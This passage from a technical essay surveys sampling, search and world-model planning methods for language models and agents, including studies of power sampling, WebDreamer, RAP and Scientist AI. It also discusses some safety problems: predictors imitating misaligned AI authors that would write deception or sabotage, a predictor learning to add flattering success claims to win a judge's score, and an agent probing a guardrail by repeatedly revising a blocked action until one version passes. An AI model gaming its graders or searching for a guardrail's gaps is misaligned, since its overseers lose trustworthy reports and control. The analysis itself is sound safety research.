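where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward any text can get. If the program rejects the text, the model writes another. The accepted texts follow the optimum from the previous section exactly, with no training. The 38% acceptance rate in the three-reply example at β = 1 means that each accepted reply takes 2.6 draws on average.

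The developer has to know $r_{\max}$, or at least some number that no reward exceeds, and the higher that number is, the more draws the program rejects. Suppose we add the fourth reply from before, which has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 4. At β = 1, it makes up only about 0.002% of the target. But its high reward lowers the other replies' acceptance probabilities, so the program accepts only about 5% of draws, or one in 20, even though the accepted replies are almost exactly the same mix as before.

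At β = 0.1 the target consists almost entirely of the fourth reply, and the program needs about a million draws to get one. In general, if the base model writes acceptable text with probability *p*, and the program accepts all of it and nothing else, the average number of draws is 1/*p*. The KL divergence between the accepted texts and the base model is log(1/*p*), so the number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence. A divergence of 10 units takes about 22,000 draws, and 20 units takes about 485 million.

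Long texts can be rare in this sense even when each part is easy to get right. If a story has 100 sentences, each independently acceptable with probability 0.9, the whole story is acceptable about once in 38,000 attempts. If the program could check each sentence as the model wrote it and replace bad ones immediately, it would need only about 111 sentences.

Reinforcement learning does much of its computation during training. Once training has made a rare kind of text twice as likely, the next batch contains twice as many examples to learn from, and the finished model can produce such text in one attempt. Training still needs some way to find the first examples. Sampling can take less compute when the developer needs such text only a few times, but an assistant that answers millions of questions would use the extra compute on every answer.

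Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* texts and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so the amount of computation is known in advance. With *n* = 4 in the original three-reply example, it returns a thorough reply 59% of the time, an adequate one 35% and a curt one 6%. No value of β gives this mix, because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores and would return the same mix if the thorough reply scored 200 instead of 2.

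Returning one of *n* draws from the base model also limits the damage a bad score can do, because no text can become more than *n* times as likely. If the reward model scores a text too highly, and the base model writes that text once in a million tries, it is returned at most four times in a million when *n* = 4. The same limit applies to rare text that is good.

### Sampling with learned look-ahead

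Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) evaluates texts while the model is still generating them. It adds a token to each of many partial texts and weights each text by how promising it is. It then resamples, copying texts with high weights and dropping many of those with low weights. To do this well, SMC needs a way to judge unfinished texts.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to make this judgement. They call it a twist function. For a partial text *s*, the ideal twist is the average value of all the ways the base model might finish it:

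$$\psi^*(s)=\sum_{\text{endings } e}\pi_0(e \mid s)\,\phi(s,e)$$

Here φ scores a finished text, and could be the probability that a rater accepts it. Suppose curt replies in our example begin with "No", and adequate and thorough ones with "Yes". The base model starts with each word half the time. The average chance of acceptance is 0.14 after "No" and 0.62 after "Yes", so after resampling about 82% of the partial replies begin with "Yes". This equals the combined share of adequate and thorough replies in the target at β = 1.

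A program can't add up every possible ending of a real text, so the trained network only approximates the ideal twist. If the network is wrong about a partial text, the program may drop the beginning of a very good answer. With enough texts running side by side, the method still converges on the right distribution, because the final weights use the true score. When φ is an exponentiated reward, the twist plays the same role as the value estimates in reinforcement learning. The developer therefore still trains a network on reward, but that network is separate and only scores text, so the base model does not change.

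Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. They looked for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, a kind of search that is useful for finding a model's rare bad behaviour. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one. Sampling many complete stories from the base model and then weighting them generally found none. Resampling with learned twists eventually sampled from the target distribution almost exactly. Also using the twists to choose each token reduced the number of parallel stories needed by orders of magnitude.

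A related test compared the token-choosing sampler with a model trained by PPO, measuring how far each was from the target. PPO was closer on reverse KL, which it minimises, with a divergence of 0.98 against 1.11. The sampler was closer on forward KL, at 1.07 against 1.32, which suggests that it left out less of the target. When the task was to write one-star reviews, the sampler was closer on both measures. When the task was to fill in missing text, each did better on one measure, but another fine-tuning method beat both. The models were small and the texts were short, so these results are weak evidence about current assistants.

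Hwang and colleagues apply a similar method, Agentic Monte Carlo, to agents that take several steps in an environment. The frozen language model first makes trial runs, and a smaller network learns from them to predict the remaining reward. Then 15 copies of the agent work on the same task. At chosen steps, the program drops some of the runs with poor prospects and duplicates better ones. At the end, it keeps the run with the highest reward.

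On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, a single run with Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.159. The best of 15 independent runs scored 0.562, and Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.625. Most of the improvement came from making many attempts. The learned look-ahead helped more on TextCraft, a crafting game, where it raised the same model's score from 0.296 with best-of-15 to 0.543. But with GPT-5.1, it lowered the TextCraft score from 0.889 to 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the stronger model's runs were too short and too similar for the look-ahead network to learn which to keep.

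Agentic Monte Carlo also beat GRPO on SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, when both used the same 3-billion-parameter model, but it needed 25 parallel runs. It could pick the best of those runs by their actual reward, which isn't always possible outside a benchmark. GPT-5.1 and the other commercial model in these tests had already gone through their developer's post-training. The method doesn't change their weights, but it can't restore any calibration that earlier training removed.

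### Sharpening a base model without a reward

One line of work drops the reward altogether and makes a base model favour the texts that it already considers likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, aim for the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete text to a power α and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}\pi_0(x')^\alpha}$$

The paper mostly uses α = 4, so an answer that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

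This differs from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities of each next token separately. Suppose, in a variation on an example by Karan and Du, that a model writes "ab" with probability 0.44 and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.28 each. With α = 2, the power distribution starts with "a" 55% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely complete text. The matching low temperature starts with "a" only 38% of the time, even though "ab" is more likely than either text that starts with "b".

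Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that repeatedly revise a sample. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. The program divides the new version's probability under the power distribution by the old version's, and corrects this ratio for how readily the model proposes each version. If the corrected ratio is at least 1, the program accepts the new version. Otherwise, it accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. After ten attempted revisions, the model goes on to the next block.

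They compared the sampler with versions of the same models that GRPO had trained on mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
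| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which was not part of the GRPO training. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling added in mathematics. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Its largest lead over GRPO was in programming with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 73.2% against 13.4%. The model scored 21.3% without GRPO training, so part of that gap comes from GRPO making it worse at programming.

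Karan and Du also found that power sampling kept more variety than GRPO. They gave each method several attempts at a mathematics problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Power sampling did better than GRPO on this measure. With many attempts, it matched the base model, while GRPO did worse than both.

Later papers made the sampling more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the revisions with sequential Monte Carlo and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain.

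The power distribution itself may not explain the gains from power sampling. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these samplers don't reach their target distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In one run of the sequential method, the effective number of parallel texts fell from 64 to about eight within 64 tokens. A much simpler method that periodically kept and copied the most likely partial texts reproduced most of the gains. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) had found that picking the most likely of 32 finished texts worked less well than power sampling, so selecting texts during generation seems to matter. Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely, but this improved accuracy only for some models and tasks.

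Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the original sampler on newer models and harder problems. On MATH-500 it beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but models trained by reinforcement learning still did much better. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% with ordinary sampling, 73.5% with power sampling and 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the sampler gave no consistent improvement, and more of its long answers ended in repetition or never reached a final answer. The advantage in variety didn't appear either. With eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

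On AIME, a one-word prompt helped the base model more than sharpening, which makes its likely texts even likelier. The model trained by reinforcement learning usually began its answers with "Alright", and when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to do the same, its score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. They also let the base model write while the trained model replaced a token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This scored 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution, but sharpening did not lead it to the few choices that mattered.

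Sharpening is also a problem for alignment because it uses no information about what people want. In the three-reply example, α = 4 raises the probability of the curt reply from 50% to 87% and lowers that of the thorough one from 20% to 2%. Sharpening can help with mathematics if a model's most likely answers also tend to be correct. But there is no reason to expect the most likely text to be the kindest or most honest, so alignment needs a rating, a reward or a well-chosen prompt to indicate which replies people prefer.

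### Dangers of a well-conditioned predictor

A predictor that works as intended and has no harmful aim of its own can still write something dangerous if the likely author of the text is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about predictions of other AI systems. Suppose someone asks a model for excellent research from the future. If the model predicts that powerful AI systems will write much of the best future research, it may produce what such a system would write. If that system would be misaligned, the output could include any deception or sabotage that system would write.

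Asking a predictor for better work can make it more likely to imitate a misaligned AI system. Suppose misaligned systems write 1% of the documents in some future and humans write the rest, but a document by one of these systems is 50 times as likely as a human's to meet the standard in the prompt. About a third of the documents that meet the standard would then come from misaligned systems.

Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy is to choose conditions that make a human author likely. If the prompt in this example also contained evidence that was 100 times as likely to accompany a human's document, the misaligned share would fall to about 0.5%. Evidence that strong is hard to find because a prompt can describe only observations, and an AI system could fake many of them. Hubinger and colleagues recommend the approach only for eliciting human-level and slightly superhuman work. A human author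 would presumably be implausible for work far beyond that level.

The same concern applies when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning is a prediction of how somebody would think, so whether you can trust it depends on whom the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt whether a model trained only on past text can predict future text. For example, it might treat a future date as a sign that a document is fiction and continue it as fiction.

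Predictions can also influence their own outcome. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of the chance that the bank will fail. If the forecast is low, they stay calm and the bank fails 20% of the time. If it is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would then both be perfectly calibrated. The average log loss is 0.50 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so a system that chose its forecasts to minimise loss would forecast 99% and cause the panic.

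Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a predictor for choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict, because the training text already exists and no prediction can change it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore assume that a predictor makes each output the best prediction it can, without trying to make later outputs easier to predict. They aren't certain that training will produce such a predictor. They think training is more likely to achieve this goal than others because prediction is a simple objective, but they also list a deceptive, power-seeking agent among the things a language model might be.

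Even a predictor without such an incentive must choose one of the two forecasts if it takes its readers into account. A developer could instead ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast. That question has a single answer, which the predictor can't affect, but the answer may become wrong once someone publishes it.

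## How can prediction and choice be kept in separate parts?

Sampling and filtering suit outputs that have no effect until somebody uses them. But when an agent is using a website, one click may submit an order or change a privacy setting, and the agent can't always undo it. A developer can have a language model predict what each possible action would do, and have a separate rule choose an action by comparing the predictions.

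### The planning loop

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent of this kind, WebDreamer. At each step, one prompt asks a language model for several possible actions, and another removes those that look irrelevant. The model then describes what would change on the page after each remaining action, and a further prompt asks for a grade of each predicted result. An ordinary program carries out the action with the best grade. The agent looks at the real page that loads and starts again. If $o_t$ is the current page and $A_t$ the set of remaining actions, the choice is

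$$a_t=\arg\max_{a\in A_t}\ \mathrm{score}(\mathrm{sim}(o_t,a))$$

where sim produces the predicted result.

In one illustration, an agent on a shopping site is choosing between clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. GPT-4o describes the page that would follow each action, then imagines a second action and its result. Each simulation gets a grade of 1 if the imagined steps complete the task, 0.5 if they are on the right track and 0 if they are wrong. The program averages each candidate's grades over several simulations. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it. The agent then discards the imagined second step, because it now has the real page to work from. Engineers call this model-predictive control, in which a controller plans some steps ahead, takes only the first, observes what happened and plans again.

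The 0.8 is not an 80% chance of success, because an action that always keeps the agent on track without finishing the task gets 0.5 even if eventual success is certain. The program uses only the order of the grades, so the loop can choose well without any calibrated probabilities.

### A tree search over predicted states

WebDreamer builds on Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which Hao, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). They used LLaMA-33B, a base model, without changing its weights. One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player moves blocks between stacks to reach a given arrangement. The state is a text description of where each block is, and an action is a move such as picking up the orange block. The model predicts what the move changes, and a program updates the description.

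RAP plans the whole solution from predicted states, without trying any move in a real environment. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising line of moves, extends it, simulates it to the end and adds the resulting rewards to the estimates for the moves along the way. At each state *s*, the search follows the action *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

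*Q* is the estimated future reward, $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the state that the action leads to, and *w* sets how much the search favours actions it has seldom tried. Suppose *w* is 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. An action tried eight times with an estimate of 0.6 scores 1.14, and an action tried twice with an estimate of 0.3 scores 1.37. The search tries the second action next, although its estimated reward is lower.

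In Blocksworld, the reward combines the probability that the model gives to a move with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. These are the percentages of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of moves they need:

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100 | 88 | 42 |
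| GPT-4, one written plan | 50 | 63 | 40 |

Ten attempts without a search hardly helped, so RAP's advantage doesn't come from extra attempts alone. But planning is easy in Blocksworld because a program lists the legal moves and checks the predicted state against the goal, so handwritten rules account for part of RAP's success.

Planning helped the language model much less on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, than in Blocksworld. In GSM8k, an action is a smaller question, and the new state adds its answer to the known values. RAP rewards a question if the model rates it as useful and if the model repeatedly gives the same answer to it. RAP solved 48.6% of the problems, compared with 46.8% for the majority answer of ten ordinary attempts. Taking a vote among RAP's own answers raised its score to 51.6%.

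The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes RAP as using the same language model for actions, predicted states and rewards. The parts are separate prompts, with separate outputs, to a single set of weights. In Zhu's terms, proposing an action and predicting its result use different conditional probabilities from one joint distribution. If *h* is the history so far, *a* an action and *o* the observation that follows, then

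$$P(a,o \mid h)=P(a \mid h)\times P(o \mid h,a)$$

An ordinary agent acts by sampling from the first factor. A planner can use that factor to propose actions, but it chooses an action using the second factor and a score. If both factors come from one network, an error in what that network has learned can affect the proposals, predictions and scores in the same way.

### Results on websites

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which picks each action directly. They also ran a tree search that clicked through real pages and went back when a path failed. That was possible only on VisualWebArena, where the researchers hosted the sites and could reset them. The other two benchmarks use live websites. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

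| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search on real pages | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o as predictor | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

The tests were small. Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks, so the improvement from 20.2% to 25.0% is five more completed tasks. Online-Mind2Web gives stronger evidence, with 11 more tasks completed out of 100.

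Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B trained further to predict the results of web actions. To create the training data, a program clicked, typed and hovered on pages from 1.2 million web addresses, and a larger model described how each page changed, which produced 3.1 million examples. With Dreamer-7B as the predictor, the agent scored four to five percentage points higher on all three benchmarks than with the original Qwen2-VL-7B. In another test, Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the grader judge the proposed actions directly. That version did only slightly better than the reactive agent, so most of the benefit comes from the predictions.

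Planning slows the agent down. A shopping task took the reactive agent 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer 179 and the tree search 786. The tree search needed 11.4 actions per task because it had to go back and repeat steps, whereas WebDreamer needed 4.5, the same as the reactive agent. On live websites, avoiding those extra actions probably matters more than saving time, because some of them would have been real purchases or messages.

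### Learning rules from failed predictions

A language model may have learned that miners use pickaxes but not which pickaxe a particular game requires. *WALL-E* (2024) corrects such gaps by comparing the model's predictions with what happened and writing rules to cover the mistakes, without changing the model's weights. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added a knowledge graph, which stores requirements such as the materials an object needs, and a scene graph, which stores where the agent has seen things.

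A language model reads the record of the agent's past actions and proposes rules, for example that the agent can't make an object unless a table is nearby. It translates the rules into short Python functions. Each function takes an observation and an action and returns whether the action will succeed, with an explanation and a suggestion if it won't. The program keeps a small set of rules that together correct as many wrong predictions as possible. If rule A corrects mistakes 1, 2 and 3, rule B corrects 3 and 4, and rule C corrects 2 and 3, the program keeps A and B.

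The agent uses this combined model to predict the result of its next planned action, and revises the plan until the model finds no violation. In one example from Mars, a game similar to Minecraft, an early prediction is wrong and an attempt to mine fails. After learning from the failure, the agent swaps its stone pickaxe for an iron one and continues towards the diamond it was sent to find. Zhou and colleagues report that the system's success rate on Mars was 16.1% to 51.6% higher than that of earlier agents. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it succeeded 98% of the time after four rounds of learning.

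The model in WALL-E 2.0 predicts only whether an action will succeed. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is enough because the resulting state can be worked out from it. If crafting a table succeeds, for example, the agent has one more table and less wood. They also wanted to avoid noise from things like weather and passing creatures. The simplification works in a game with fixed recipes, but it would be a poor basis for avoiding side effects, because an email sent to the wrong person still counts as a success.

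### Training the predictor with rewards

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve the predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes one such method, RWML. The model first acts in an environment to produce records, each containing a situation, an action and the situation that followed. It then reasons about each action and writes a prediction of the next situation. Another network turns the prediction and the actual next situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

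The same model later acts as the agent. On ALFWorld, RWML alone raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 13.0% to 32.6%, although the training never rewarded finishing a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task success reached 81.0%, and RWML followed by that training reached 87.9%. On τ² Bench, where the agent handles customer service requests, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 31.9% to 38.8% with RWML alone and 43.7% with both kinds of training. As a control, the researchers rewarded the model only for writing predictions in the right format. Success rates were then 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ² Bench, so most of RWML's gain came from learning to predict.

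RWML's reward favours predicting the most common outcome, which is a problem if the planner needs probabilities. Suppose an action opens the right page 70% of the time and an error page 30% of the time. A model that predicts each result as often as it occurs gets an average reward of 0.58, because its predictions match the real result only 58% of the time. A model that always predicts the right page gets 0.70. Reward causes the same collapse in an ordinary policy. RWML's KL penalty can limit the effect, but the reward itself, unlike log loss, does not encourage the model to match the frequencies.

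*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained larger predictors on more than 10 million records from seven kinds of environment, including web browsers, phones and command-line terminals. Training began with ordinary text prediction, continued with examples of reasoning about the next state and ended with reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from a language model that compared each prediction with the real result, and the rest came from programs that checked the prediction. On the team's own test of prediction quality, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. Predicting search results was the hardest part, with a score of 37.8.

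The team also trained a smaller model only to predict the next state, then used it as an agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done through a terminal, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Among steps where the model's reasoning stated what would happen next, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, though training may have changed which steps included a prediction.

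One task required the agent to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that new routing settings would fix this and kept changing them until time ran out. The trained model predicted that the server would reject an unknown address before consulting the routing settings. The model added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded.

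In this example, the agent predicts and chooses in the same stream of reasoning. No separate program compares the options or makes the agent act on its prediction, so the finished agent is model-free by the standard of system design, even though reinforcement learning trained it as a world model. Training with reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a model-free system, however. The RWML paper describes RLVR-World, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate predictor. A controller can plan with that predictor, and such a system would be model-based.

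### How errors grow and how search finds them

A plan several steps long depends on several predictions, and one mistake can spoil the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this on 44 web tasks with 141 decisions. With GPT-4o as the predictor, the right action scored at least as well as every alternative in 81% of decisions, but it did so at every decision in only 52% of tasks. That is about what independent errors would produce over three decisions per task. The test is lenient because it counts ties as correct.

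Looking further ahead therefore has limited value. WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step, and its advantage over the reactive agent shrank with two or three. Longer simulations often included useful actions that weren't possible on the predicted page, so every plan began to look fairly good. RAP's success rate also fell on longer puzzles when it used Llama-2 70B with ten iterations in the harder of two settings. It solved 74% of Blocksworld puzzles that needed six moves, 17% of those that needed ten and 9% of those that needed twelve. The small number of iterations may explain part of that decline, because longer puzzles have many more possible plans.

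Observing the real result after every step keeps these errors from building up over a task, but it doesn't help if the first action is irreversible.

A more serious problem is that a planner looks for the action with the best predicted result, which may be an action the predictor overrates. Suppose a predictor gives one action in 100 a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 10%, and correctly gives the rest a 60% chance. The average gap between forecasts and frequencies is only 0.8 percentage points, so the predictor looks very well calibrated. But the planner picks an overrated action whenever one is among its options. The chance of that is 3% when it compares three random actions and 63% when it compares 100. With 100 actions, the planner succeeds about 28% of the time overall, less than half as often as an agent that chooses at random.

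Good average calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good plans, and more computation can make them worse. Drawing only a few samples limits how likely rare text is to be chosen, and a similar limit applies to planning. A planner that considers a few ordinary actions is less likely to find a blind spot in the model's predictions than one that searches widely, though it may miss the best action.

Training rewards can also create blind spots in the predictor. The Qwen Team found that during reinforcement learning, its predictor added favourable phrases, such as a statement that an operation had completed successfully, because the judging model scored such predictions higher. A planner that graded those predictions would favour actions that only sounded successful. To counter this, the team used exact checks to reward some predictions and hid the predictor's reasoning from the judge. The same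 problem occurred in RWML when a language model graded predictions on a continuous scale, and success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, below that of the untrained model.

An agent trained inside a simulator also adapts to that simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a simulated search engine that was instructed to leave full answers out of its summaries. Agents trained with it went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0. Agents trained with a real search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because the real summaries often contained enough information. Opening more pages was useful in this case, and the simulator-trained agents scored 50.3 on a real search benchmark, against 45.6 for the others. Agents that learned to use software tools in a simulator without such instructions improved little on one benchmark and became slightly worse on another.

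Some defences work at the planning stage. WebDreamer's grading prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may be unrealistic and an instruction to treat implausible ones as probable failures. WALL-E collects the cases where prediction and reality differ and writes rules for them. Both can correct ordinary mistakes, but the grader may miss the same errors the predictor makes, and WALL-E detects a mistake only after the agent has acted on it.

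The source of the proposals matters too, because a planner can choose only from the actions it is given. In WebDreamer, the proposals come from GPT-4o, which had already been fine-tuned on human preferences, and Dreamer-7B began as an instruction-tuned model. Like sampling from a tuned model, a planning loop can't undo the effects of fine-tuning, which may include making the model less likely to suggest certain actions. RAP uses an unmodified base model in every role, which is closer to what Steiner had in mind, but researchers have moved towards tuned models because they are more capable.

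### A predictor with no goal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a predictor that is not part of an agent. Their design, Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They intend it to explain what people do instead of imitating them. When a falsehood is popular, a base model predicts it as likely text, but Scientist AI should explain why people write it and give it a low probability of being true.

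Keeping several theories matters when the system estimates risk. Suppose one theory has a 70% probability and implies a 1% chance that an action causes harm, while another has a 30% probability and implies a 40% chance. The weighted average is 12.7%. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1% and might allow the action. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail for other AI agents, blocking any proposed action whose probability of harm is above a limit people have set. They also see the system as a tool for scientists and for research on building more capable AI safely.

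Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to keep goals from emerging. The training objective would not depend on the system's effects in the world, so the system would gain nothing by influencing events. Users could also ask about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence, which avoids self-fulfilling forecasts like the one about the bank. They also argue that the training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. This is still a research plan, and the claim that the system would be safe by design depends on training getting close enough to that solution, including on questions unlike the training data.

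One objection to all these designs is that putting a predictor in a loop creates an agent again. WebDreamer has a goal, the task description in the grader's prompt, and takes whatever action seems most likely to achieve it. Gu and colleagues set out to build better agents, as did Zhou and colleagues, who justify the world model by arguing that agents are less reliable and less safe when they act without checking their plans. Separating prediction from choice puts the goal in a prompt that a developer can read and change, which is an advantage over a goal spread through the weights. But a planner with a badly chosen goal can still do harm, and a better predictor makes it more effective at pursuing that goal.

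Bengio and colleagues reply that much useful work doesn't require an agent. They argue that a system can generate hypotheses and help design experiments from its probabilities alone, and that it can predict how agents behave without being one. This seems right as long as people ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. If a scientist asks for the chance of success of 1,000 experiments and runs the most promising ones, the scientist and the machine together carry out the same loop as WebDreamer, but the scientist sets the goal and makes the final choice. If the scientist's part were automated too, the combined system would be an agent.

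The guardrail only allows or blocks actions that another system proposes, so the predictor doesn't propose actions itself. But an agent that keeps revising a blocked action until one version passes is searching for the guardrail's mistakes. If each version of a harmful action has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 versions does is about 63%. A developer who relies on such a guardrail would have to limit the number of attempts or stop the agent after repeated refusals.

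## Does fine-tuning make a model worse at predicting text?

The usual kinds of fine-tuning do make language models worse at predicting text that other people wrote, and newer models show the same loss as older ones. It is less clear whether a model has to lose this ability in order to act well. The standard measure is perplexity, which is the log loss in a more readable form. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

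$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Its perplexity is 4, because giving every token a probability of 1/4 would make the whole text equally likely. Lower is better. If another model gives the same tokens 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, it does better on the second token, but the bad miss on the third raises its perplexity to 7.4.

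Like the log loss, perplexity is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so it punishes overconfidence.

### The measurements of 2024

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained with RLHF, using nine collections of text. Three were typical of pretraining data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), and two contained news stories and papers newer than the models. The other four contained instructions with responses, or conversations with chat assistants.

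The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine. This is unsurprising for Wikipedia, since RLHF doesn't reward predicting encyclopedia articles, but they also did worse on the chat data, which resembles what they learned to write. For similar models, *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 from Llama 2 7B to its chat version, and by nearly 3 from OLMo-7B to a version tuned on preferences.

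The loss could have been superficial. If RLHF had only made the probabilities too extreme, the models might still rank possible next tokens in the right order. Li and colleagues tested this with the Shannon Game, in which a model goes through its candidates from most to least likely until it reaches the right one. The texts were stories from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word:

| Model | Exact answers | Average wrong guesses |
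|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The RLHF models also ranked the candidate words less accurately, so rescaling their probabilities can't fully correct their predictions. In the larger model, though, RLHF hardly changed how often the top-ranked word was correct. Most of the decline was in the ranking of less likely words.

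Li and colleagues also trained every model further on text from each collection. If RLHF had only suppressed the models' old predictions, this training should have restored them quickly. The RLHF models improved, but the base models, given the same training, stayed ahead. Longer training might have closed the gap, so the result doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone, and Li and colleagues claim only that recovery isn't trivial. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that, on two narrower tasks, post-training mostly changed how models turn what they represent into answers.

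The RLHF models had usually gone through supervised fine-tuning first, so the comparison can't tell us which stage did the damage.

### Text that the model can predict

The RLHF models were very good at predicting their own writing. When they continued their own text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text.

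RLHF models mostly lost this certainty on human text. Li and colleagues counted how many tokens each model assigned a probability above one in 100 million. RLHF models had far fewer such tokens than base models on their own text, but slightly more on human text.

To find out which text the models gave such high probability, Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short phrases, but the answers from an RLHF model still shared long passages. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

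They then lined up the answers with a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. For many prompts, such as one about the differences between Python and JavaScript, the answers contained the same passages, word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans. Base models' answers to the same prompts had no such shared passages.

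Li and colleagues suggest that the anchor spans work as an outline, letting the model prepare for sentences it is nearly certain to reach. They found some support for this in Llama 2 7B. A linear classifier using the activity of a late layer predicted the next few tokens more accurately for the RLHF version than for the base model. But text that repeats across samples is easier to predict anyway, so this result doesn't show that the model prepares for those sentences.

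### Why acting might require predictability

Li and colleagues argue that the loss of prediction may be the price of acting well. Planning is useful only to the extent that an agent can control what happens next. They express this with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation *s* under the best choice of action:

$$V(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

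Here *R* is the immediate reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the same for every action, so is the sum, and the agent gains nothing by looking ahead.

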